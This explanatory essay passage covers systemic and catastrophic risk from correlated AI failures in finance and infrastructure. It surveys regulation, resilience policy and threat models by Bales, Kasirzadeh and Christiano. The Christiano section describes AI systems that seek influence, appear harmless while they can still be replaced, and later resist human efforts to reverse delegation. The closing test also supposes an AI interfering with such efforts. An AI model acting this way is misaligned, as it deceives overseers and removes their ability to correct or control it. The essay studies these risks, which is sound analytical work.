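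Either policy could backfire if the smaller suppliers are less reliable. If each separate supplier had a 5 per cent chance of failing, the expected public loss would be about 36 a year instead of 5. Separation would then save the public only 14 and cost the banks 20, not counting the banks' own extra outages. A regulator needs to know how reliable the alternatives are before it pushes firms towards them.

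Security is also harder for small firms to afford, because much of its cost is fixed. A bank with 100,000 customers may need the same monitoring software as one with 10 million. The ESRB expects small institutions to bear a disproportionate burden and suggests that existing joint defence schemes could add AI tools. That would lower each bank's costs, but if every member used the same tool, they would all be exposed to the attacks it missed.

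### What financial authorities have done

The Bank of England's work covers both routes through which trouble spreads. In April 2025 its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, set out four concerns: AI in banks' and insurers' main decisions, AI in trading, dependence on a few AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. In a 2024 survey, about half of the financial firms that responded only partly understood the AI they used.

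An earlier edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* asks important firms to consider which of their services are vital to the country's financial stability, as well as the risks to their own business. The Bank also runs stress tests based on cyberattacks. In one, firms supplied data and attended workshops on how they would respond. Both the firms and the Bank analysed the effects on operations, finances and public confidence. A test that includes many firms can reveal that several rely on the same backup, which none of them would discover alone.

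QA Financial reports that in spring 2026 the Bank told members of Parliament it was also simulating how AI trading agents might herd under stress. The results will depend heavily on the simulation's design, since in earlier laboratory markets the same kinds of model produced calm prices or bubbles depending on how traders earned their money.

Authorities have less control over technology suppliers, most of which are not financial firms. One supplier may serve hundreds of financial institutions and be a single point of failure for many of them (Chapel, Cho and colleagues). Britain created a Critical Third Parties regime to set resilience standards for such suppliers, but it applies only to those the Treasury designates. In spring 2026 Meg Hillier, chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees the Treasury, complained that these powers were "sitting unused".

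Canada has considered similar rules. Participants at its workshop were asked what would most strengthen resilience against the failure of outside suppliers, and could each pick two answers. Fifty-two per cent chose legislation to regulate AI providers, and 27 per cent chose moving models to alternative suppliers.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires many financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. Supervisors can use the registers to find suppliers that many firms share. The European Systemic Risk Board warns that the registers may miss dependencies further down the chain, such as free software inside a supplier's product, and that some firms don't have to keep a register. It concludes that individual firms can't manage these risks alone, and that no existing framework would fully control them.

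### What "systemic risk" means in EU law

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for risks from individual general-purpose models, rather than for the risk that a whole system will stop working. As Hacker and colleagues explain, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

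The Digital Services Act uses the term "systemic risk" for harms from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It lists these harms instead of defining the term. They include the spread of illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children.

These laws can miss a cascade if no advanced model is involved, even though they can cover other kinds of serious harm. Suppose 200 water companies use maintenance models from different developers, each trained with a hundredth of the computing power set as the AI Act's threshold. If all the models overlook the same early sign of pump failure, they could cause water shortages in several countries. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, but only if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.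 The Act also requires risk management for high-risk uses of AI, but this applies to each system separately.

A code of practice for developers of advanced models has a similar gap. It singles out four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list includes the cyberattacks that worry the ESRB but omits correlated mistakes by ordinary models.

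Hacker and colleagues want the EU to stop limiting its definition of systemic risk to the most advanced models and to stop requiring that the risk affect the EU market. Lawmakers could still reserve the strictest duties for large developers. They also want joint assessments when a company builds AI into a large platform, because the platform can spread one model's error to millions of people. With these changes, the law would cover more models and harms. But a developer that assesses its own model can't easily discover that 199 others make the same mistake, so an authority would still have to compare models and find out who depends on them.

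### Preparing without knowing the odds

Nobody can reliably estimate how likely most of these failures are. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case for resilience on this uncertainty in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. No comparable record or precise model exists for AI risk, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

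Suppose a restriction on AI would cost 10 and prevent a disaster that would cost 10,000. The restriction is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1 per cent, but if estimates range from 0.01 to 10 per cent, we can't tell whether it is. A backup system that costs 10 and saves 15 in ordinary outages is worthwhile whichever estimate is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm. They recommend strengthening democratic institutions, building technical expertise in government, and investing in early warning, incident reporting and AI for defenders. They think these policies will help however AI develops. They also favour having several regulators instead of one and more competition, including models that anyone can download, but concede that these latter measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

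"AI as Normal Technology" opposes most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, partly because such limits would leave many products dependent on a few models. It compares this danger to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Restrictions also give little protection once somebody steals a model or learns to build one cheaply.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. The ESRB expects this in the long run, but thinks attackers will have a decisive advantage first, because defenders have to test their changes, wait for suppliers and maintain old systems. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), published two months before the ESRB's report, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the transition won't be smooth and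 that restricting access might help briefly. But they think restrictions can gain only a few months, which governments should use to protect hospitals, schools and power grids.

According to the FSB (2026), Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of advanced models as a priority, and financial firms to improve their ability to recover. The two approaches can work together, because delaying a release gives defenders time to repair the flaws that the new model can find.

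Kapoor and Narayanan also offer a political reason why governments neglect resilience. Building resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a government can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. The companies bear most of the cost of a restriction, but taxpayers would have to fund better defences for schools and hospitals.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes another of their premises, that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. If it spreads quickly, organisations will have less time to install backups and train people to use them. That would weaken the case for relying on resilience alone, but make it more urgent to start building it.

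Pendleton and colleagues at Carnegie similarly recommend that governments and companies apply the safeguards developed for earlier digital technologies to AI in critical infrastructure now, before its design becomes too expensive to change. They think the current investment boom can absorb the extra cost. For example, a water company can include hand-operated valves in a new plant for little extra money. Adding them ten years later may mean shutting the plant down and then training staff who have never run it without the AI.

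## Could such a failure do lasting damage to civilisation?

AI could plausibly make a severe crisis worse, but the argument that it could do permanent damage is much more speculative. A breakdown of AI systems would do lasting harm only if it grew into a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people and left the survivors unable to rebuild, or if it put someone or something in control that people could never remove.

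### From an outage to a permanent loss

After a costly outage, people restore the service and return to normal life. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 cost large American companies billions of dollars, but nearly all the affected computers were working again within ten days. To become a global catastrophe, an outage would have to cut off food, water, power or medicine on several continents for longer than people could manage with stocks and improvised substitutes.

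In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) use the death of 10 per cent of the world's population as a rough threshold for a global catastrophe. That would now be more than 800 million people, over 100 times the reported deaths from COVID-19 by January 2023. Even the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, or roughly 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population, would fall below this threshold.

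Philosophers call a permanent loss of humanity's prospects an existential catastrophe. Extinction is the clearest case, but a collapse from which civilisation never recovered would also count, even if people survived. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, add the possibility that AI could help a totalitarian regime "lock in" its rule for an extremely long time.

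*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the route to lasting damage into steps. A fault involving AI must have serious effects in the real world, spread widely, continue despite attempts to stop it, cause a catastrophe and leave people unable to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. Studies of blackouts, for example, can show how faults spread, but not whether survivors could rebuild. The paper also describes a route without a sudden disaster, in which people gradually hand authority to AI and lose every realistic way of taking it back.

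### How separate harms could combine

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales argues that AI could cause a "polycrisis", a group of crises that make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes three claims:

- AI will cause several distinct harms.
- These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

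He doesn't argue that this will happen, only that it is plausible enough to investigate.

Bales assumes that AI becomes far more capable and widespread, but that no single government or company dominates the world. He also assumes that change is slow enough for people to keep up, at least with the help of AI tools, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. These assumptions exclude the familiar scenario of a sudden takeover by one superintelligent machine. The world he assumes is fairly similar to the present one, so his argument is relevant to power grids, banks and hospitals.

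The claim about several harms has the most support. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, help with biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth. When he finished the paper in February 2025, he considered the hacking abilities of language models rudimentary, but by July 2026 the newest models could complete every step of a simulated attack on a company network. Because he is studying the worst cases, he leaves out benefits such as better cyber defence, so his list doesn't show that AI does more harm than good. Accidents count against AI only if they do more damage than accidents in the systems it replaces. Bales points out that this could happen even if AI makes fewer mistakes, because a single mistake could bring down a whole connected system.

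He argues that harms interact because some weaken a society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, and repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions. Wealthy people may do little about problems that their money protects them from, while disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on a response. A hypothetical country with 100 emergency engineers could cope with either a cyberattack on its water supply that needed 70 of them or a major blackout that needed 60. If both happened at once, it would be 30 engineers short.

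Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales accepts that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other accidents, and that AI might make governments more capable. The harms are therefore likely to affect one another, but it is less clear that the overall effect will be much worse.

The claim about catastrophe is the weakest. Bales describes three ways it could happen: a few people or states gain lasting control, institutions delegate so much to AI that people can no longer steer society, or AI systems seize power from a society too weak to resist. None of these requires infrastructure to collapse. Power stations, for example, could keep running under a permanent dictatorship. Systemic failure matters in these cases mainly because it weakens the institutions that would otherwise resist. Bales only briefly mentions the more direct danger that a weakened society would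 be more vulnerable to a pandemic or nuclear war.

Each of these outcomes also requires some of his initial assumptions to stop being true. He replies that those assumptions describe only the start of the process. That is reasonable, but he must then explain why, for instance, rival governments would fail to stop one of them from gaining complete control.

The overall chance depends heavily on the third claim, as some invented numbers illustrate. If the first claim has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and the second a 50 per cent chance given the first, there is a 45 per cent chance that both are true. If the third has a chance of between 0.01 and 10 per cent given the first two, the chance that all three are true is between about 0.005 and 4.5 per cent. Proving the first two claims would only roughly double these figures, while moving from the bottom to the top of the range for the third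 multiplies the overall chance by a thousand.

### A gradual weakening and a final shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse.

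She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Years of disinformation, surveillance, job losses and insecure household devices have left people poorer and distrustful. An AI-driven cyberattack then disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and false stories already circulating make it harder to restore order. Other AI systems fail in the unfamiliar conditions, disrupting hospitals and communications, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

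Damage can accumulate even if the shocks don't get larger. Suppose a grid company has 40 spare transformers, each attack destroys ten of the transformers in use, and suppliers deliver two a month. If attacks come every six months, the company restocks fully before the next one. If they come every three months, it receives only six replacements for every ten it uses, and by the ninth attack, two years after the first, it has too few spares to repair all the damage.

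Bales and Kasirzadeh describe similar dangers, but Bales focuses on general ways societies lose the ability to respond, while Kasirzadeh traces how disruptions spread between economic, political and military systems. Her account also depends more on a final trigger.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, citing the global disruption caused by COVID-19. That connection explains how a collapse could reach every region, but not why it would be permanent. COVID-19 spread almost everywhere, but societies kept functioning.

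Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions well enough to predict a collapse. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to monitor different sectors together and to test her account with simulations. Until researchers do that, her scenario shows that such a sequence is conceivable but doesn't establish how likely it is.

### When people can no longer take over

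In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a world that has come to depend on automated systems and cannot recover when many of them fail together. He calls this a "correlated automation failure".

He expects such a failure to happen during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, when society is already vulnerable. The shock pushes some AI systems into conditions unlike those in their training, and they start to fail. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, which pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions. Frightened people make mistakes too, and the incentives that normally keep institutions working break down.

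A small failure of this kind happened in 2020, when stock-control systems failed because customers suddenly changed what they bought. Staff corrected the forecasts by hand, but in Christiano's scenario people depend on the machines too heavily to do that.

The cascade needs only a shared weakness, but Christiano's reason for thinking it would be permanent is more controversial. He fears that training could produce AI systems that seek influence. While people can still replace them, such systems can best gain influence by being useful and appearing harmless. Once society could not recover from their failure, they would have less reason to cooperate. People can repair the system after an ordinary accident, but here they would face capable AI systems that they probably could not remove.

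Christiano thought such behaviour could plausibly arise by default, but he didn't know how often. These systems also might not seek a breakdown. The most influential ones would lose the most from it, so they might try to prevent it.

In a later interview on the AXRP podcast (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to reverse mass delegation to AI. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them from trying. Dependence could trap a society even if its AI had no goals of its own, whereas the second reason requires AI that is able and inclined to resist.

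### How a fragile system makes a shock worse

AI can worsen a disaster that it didn't start. Arnscheidt and colleagues distinguish a hazard, such as a volcanic eruption, from the vulnerability of the society it strikes. They use the term "amplification" for the process by which damage grows beyond the direct impact. In 2021, for example, a container ship blocked the Suez Canal, and the disruption to trade cost billions of dollars.

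An AI failure can make a disaster more harmful without making it more likely. Suppose an eruption cuts a country's food supply by 10 per cent, and reserves can cover a shortfall of 15 per cent until the next harvest, so everyone can eat. If the AI that schedules deliveries fails in these unusual conditions, and another 10 per cent of the normal supply spoils in warehouses, the shortfall rises to 20 per cent and people go hungry because the reserves are too small.

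Arnscheidt and colleagues think the world has become more vulnerable because it is more connected, less varied and more dependent on technology that no individual fully understands. As in the models of bank lending, the connections help absorb small shocks but can spread large ones.

Arnscheidt and colleagues also describe "latent risk", which stays dormant until conditions change. If a water company's staff forget how to run the pumps by hand, the loss harms nobody until the software fails. On a global scale, a collapsed civilisation might struggle to industrialise again because earlier generations have used up most of the easily reached coal and oil. Survivors might also be too few and scattered to cooperate well, but they could salvage metal from ruined cities. The researchers acknowledge that any account of life after a collapse is speculative.

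### The case for recovery

People have repeatedly rebuilt after disasters far worse than any computer failure. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, yet European civilisation survived. Germany and Japan were in ruins in 1945 and among the world's richest countries a few decades later. Economies also recovered from the Great Depression. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, take existential risk from AI seriously, but cite research estimating that an irrecoverable collapse is extremely unlikely.

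If a disaster killed 90 per cent of the world's population, about 800 million people would survive, roughly as many as were alive in 1750, shortly before the Industrial Revolution. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* notes that a population far smaller than today's could still preserve enough genetic diversity and basic knowledge to continue. It adds that there has been very little research on the subject, so this view could be wrong.

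Survivors would probably not have to start from nothing. *How long until recovery after collapse?*, part of a continuing review of research on societal collapse, explains that recovery time depends on how far a society falls and what level it wants to regain. A society that kept its farms, tools and written knowledge would skip the slow move from hunting and gathering to agriculture. An AI failure might destroy even less, because a software fault, unlike a war, can leave factories standing and engineers alive.

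Failures also reveal weaknesses that people can fix. CrowdStrike began releasing updates in stages after the 2024 outage, and American regulators are writing rules for data centres because several groups of them disconnected from the grid. A system that has many small failures may therefore become safer than one that has never been tested.

Regions can also disconnect from one another. If ten regions each have a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in a crisis, and the collapses are independent, the chance that all ten collapse is one in ten billion. Surviving regions can send food, equipment and experts to the others.

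AI may also speed up recovery by helping engineers find damage, restore software or plan deliveries when staff are short. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that faster scientific progress could help people avert threats such as a global pandemic. If AI shortens ten ordinary crises for every one it worsens, society may have larger reserves when a severe crisis occurs.

### Why the next recovery could be harder

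History is less reassuring if modern failures spread faster. The Black Death took years to cross Europe, while the Virginia data centres disconnected from the grid within seconds. A fast failure leaves less time to isolate regions or protect supplies. But recovery can also be fast, because engineers can sometimes reverse a bad software change within hours. Speed is most dangerous when a fault causes physical damage before anyone can act, for example by destroying equipment that takes months to replace.

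Recovery also depends on people who can work without the automation. Nash (2024) reviewed 189 software incidents involving automation and found that people had to intervene to resolve 75 per cent of them. That figure may be too high for automation in general, since faults that software fixes by itself are less likely to be reported. Still, it suggests that human skill matters most when automation fails.

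Automation can also hinder the people responding to a failure. Woods (2025) presents findings from aviation that automated systems can counteract a crew's attempts to regain control, or compensate for another system's fault until the aircraft is in an unusual state that is harder to recover from. Similar behaviour in a power grid or hospital could leave staff with a failing service in an unfamiliar situation.

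Several shocks at once would strain the same reserves. If severe shocks arrive at random, on average once a decade, and recovery takes one year, there is about a 10 per cent chance that another arrives before recovery is complete. If recovery takes three years, the chance rises to about 26 per cent. Slower recovery therefore makes overlapping crises more common even if shocks do not become more frequent.

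Shared dependence also weakens the protection that separate regions provide. If each of ten regions has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of losing them all is one in ten billion. A 1 per cent chance that a common supplier or design flaw brings down all ten raises that to about 1 per cent. Learning from failures also has limits. Christiano warns that if engineers are good at fixing small failures, society may never experience the medium-sized failure that would persuade it to reduce its dependence.

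Past recoveries can't rule out a permanent loss either. Even if each of 20 great shocks had a 14 per cent chance of causing one, all 20 would end in recovery about 5 per cent of the time. The record is also biased, because nobody would be alive to study a disaster that had caused extinction. But statistics aren't the only reason to expect recovery. People live in many places, can grow food without computers and can relearn lost skills.

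These replies make it more plausible that AI could turn a severe crisis into a global catastrophe, but they give much less reason to think the damage would be permanent. Permanent damage would require something that kept people from rebuilding, such as exhausted resources, or a regime or AI systems that they could not remove.

### What evidence should change our minds?

Nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of lasting damage. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that the global system is too complex for anyone to know its full state. But several of the steps towards such damage are measurable.

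A useful test would be to turn off the AI in an essential service, under safe conditions, and time how long staff can maintain a minimum level of service. A water company might manage for ten days. If it needs three days to restore its AI, it has a week to spare. If staff can last only two days in a repeat test a few years later, the company can no longer get through the same outage. Some tests should include several organisations at once, as the Bank of England's stress tests do. If staff could still keep services running for much longer than it took to restore the AI, even as AI use grew, Christiano's scenario would look less likely.

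Recovery times could provide another warning. In a simple model, a disturbance shrinks over time in proportion to

e^(−kt)

where t is time and k measures how strongly the system returns to normal. The disturbance halves every 0.69/k days. If k falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per day, the halving time rises from about 1.4 days to 7, although the system still recovers. A steady fall in k would suggest that the system is losing resilience.

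To tell whether recovery is slowing, researchers would need to compare shocks of similar size and type. The recent outages at CrowdStrike, Amazon and Microsoft differ too much to show a trend. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that early-warning signals have often been better at explaining past tipping points than at predicting new ones. A large enough shock could also make a system collapse without recovery slowing first, so stable recovery times would be only partly reassuring.

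Researchers could test Bales's claim about interaction by comparing places hit by two crises at once with similar places hit by only one. His argument would be stronger if the combined damage were often several times larger than the sum of the separate damages, especially where institutions were already exhausted, and weaker if it were usually close to that sum.

Governments could test whether delegation is still reversible by asking organisations to take some decisions back from AI for a month. If staff could do the work at modest extra cost, dependence would be manageable. If they could not, or if an AI system interfered with the attempt, there would be much more reason to worry about permanent loss of control, even if every service had been running smoothly.
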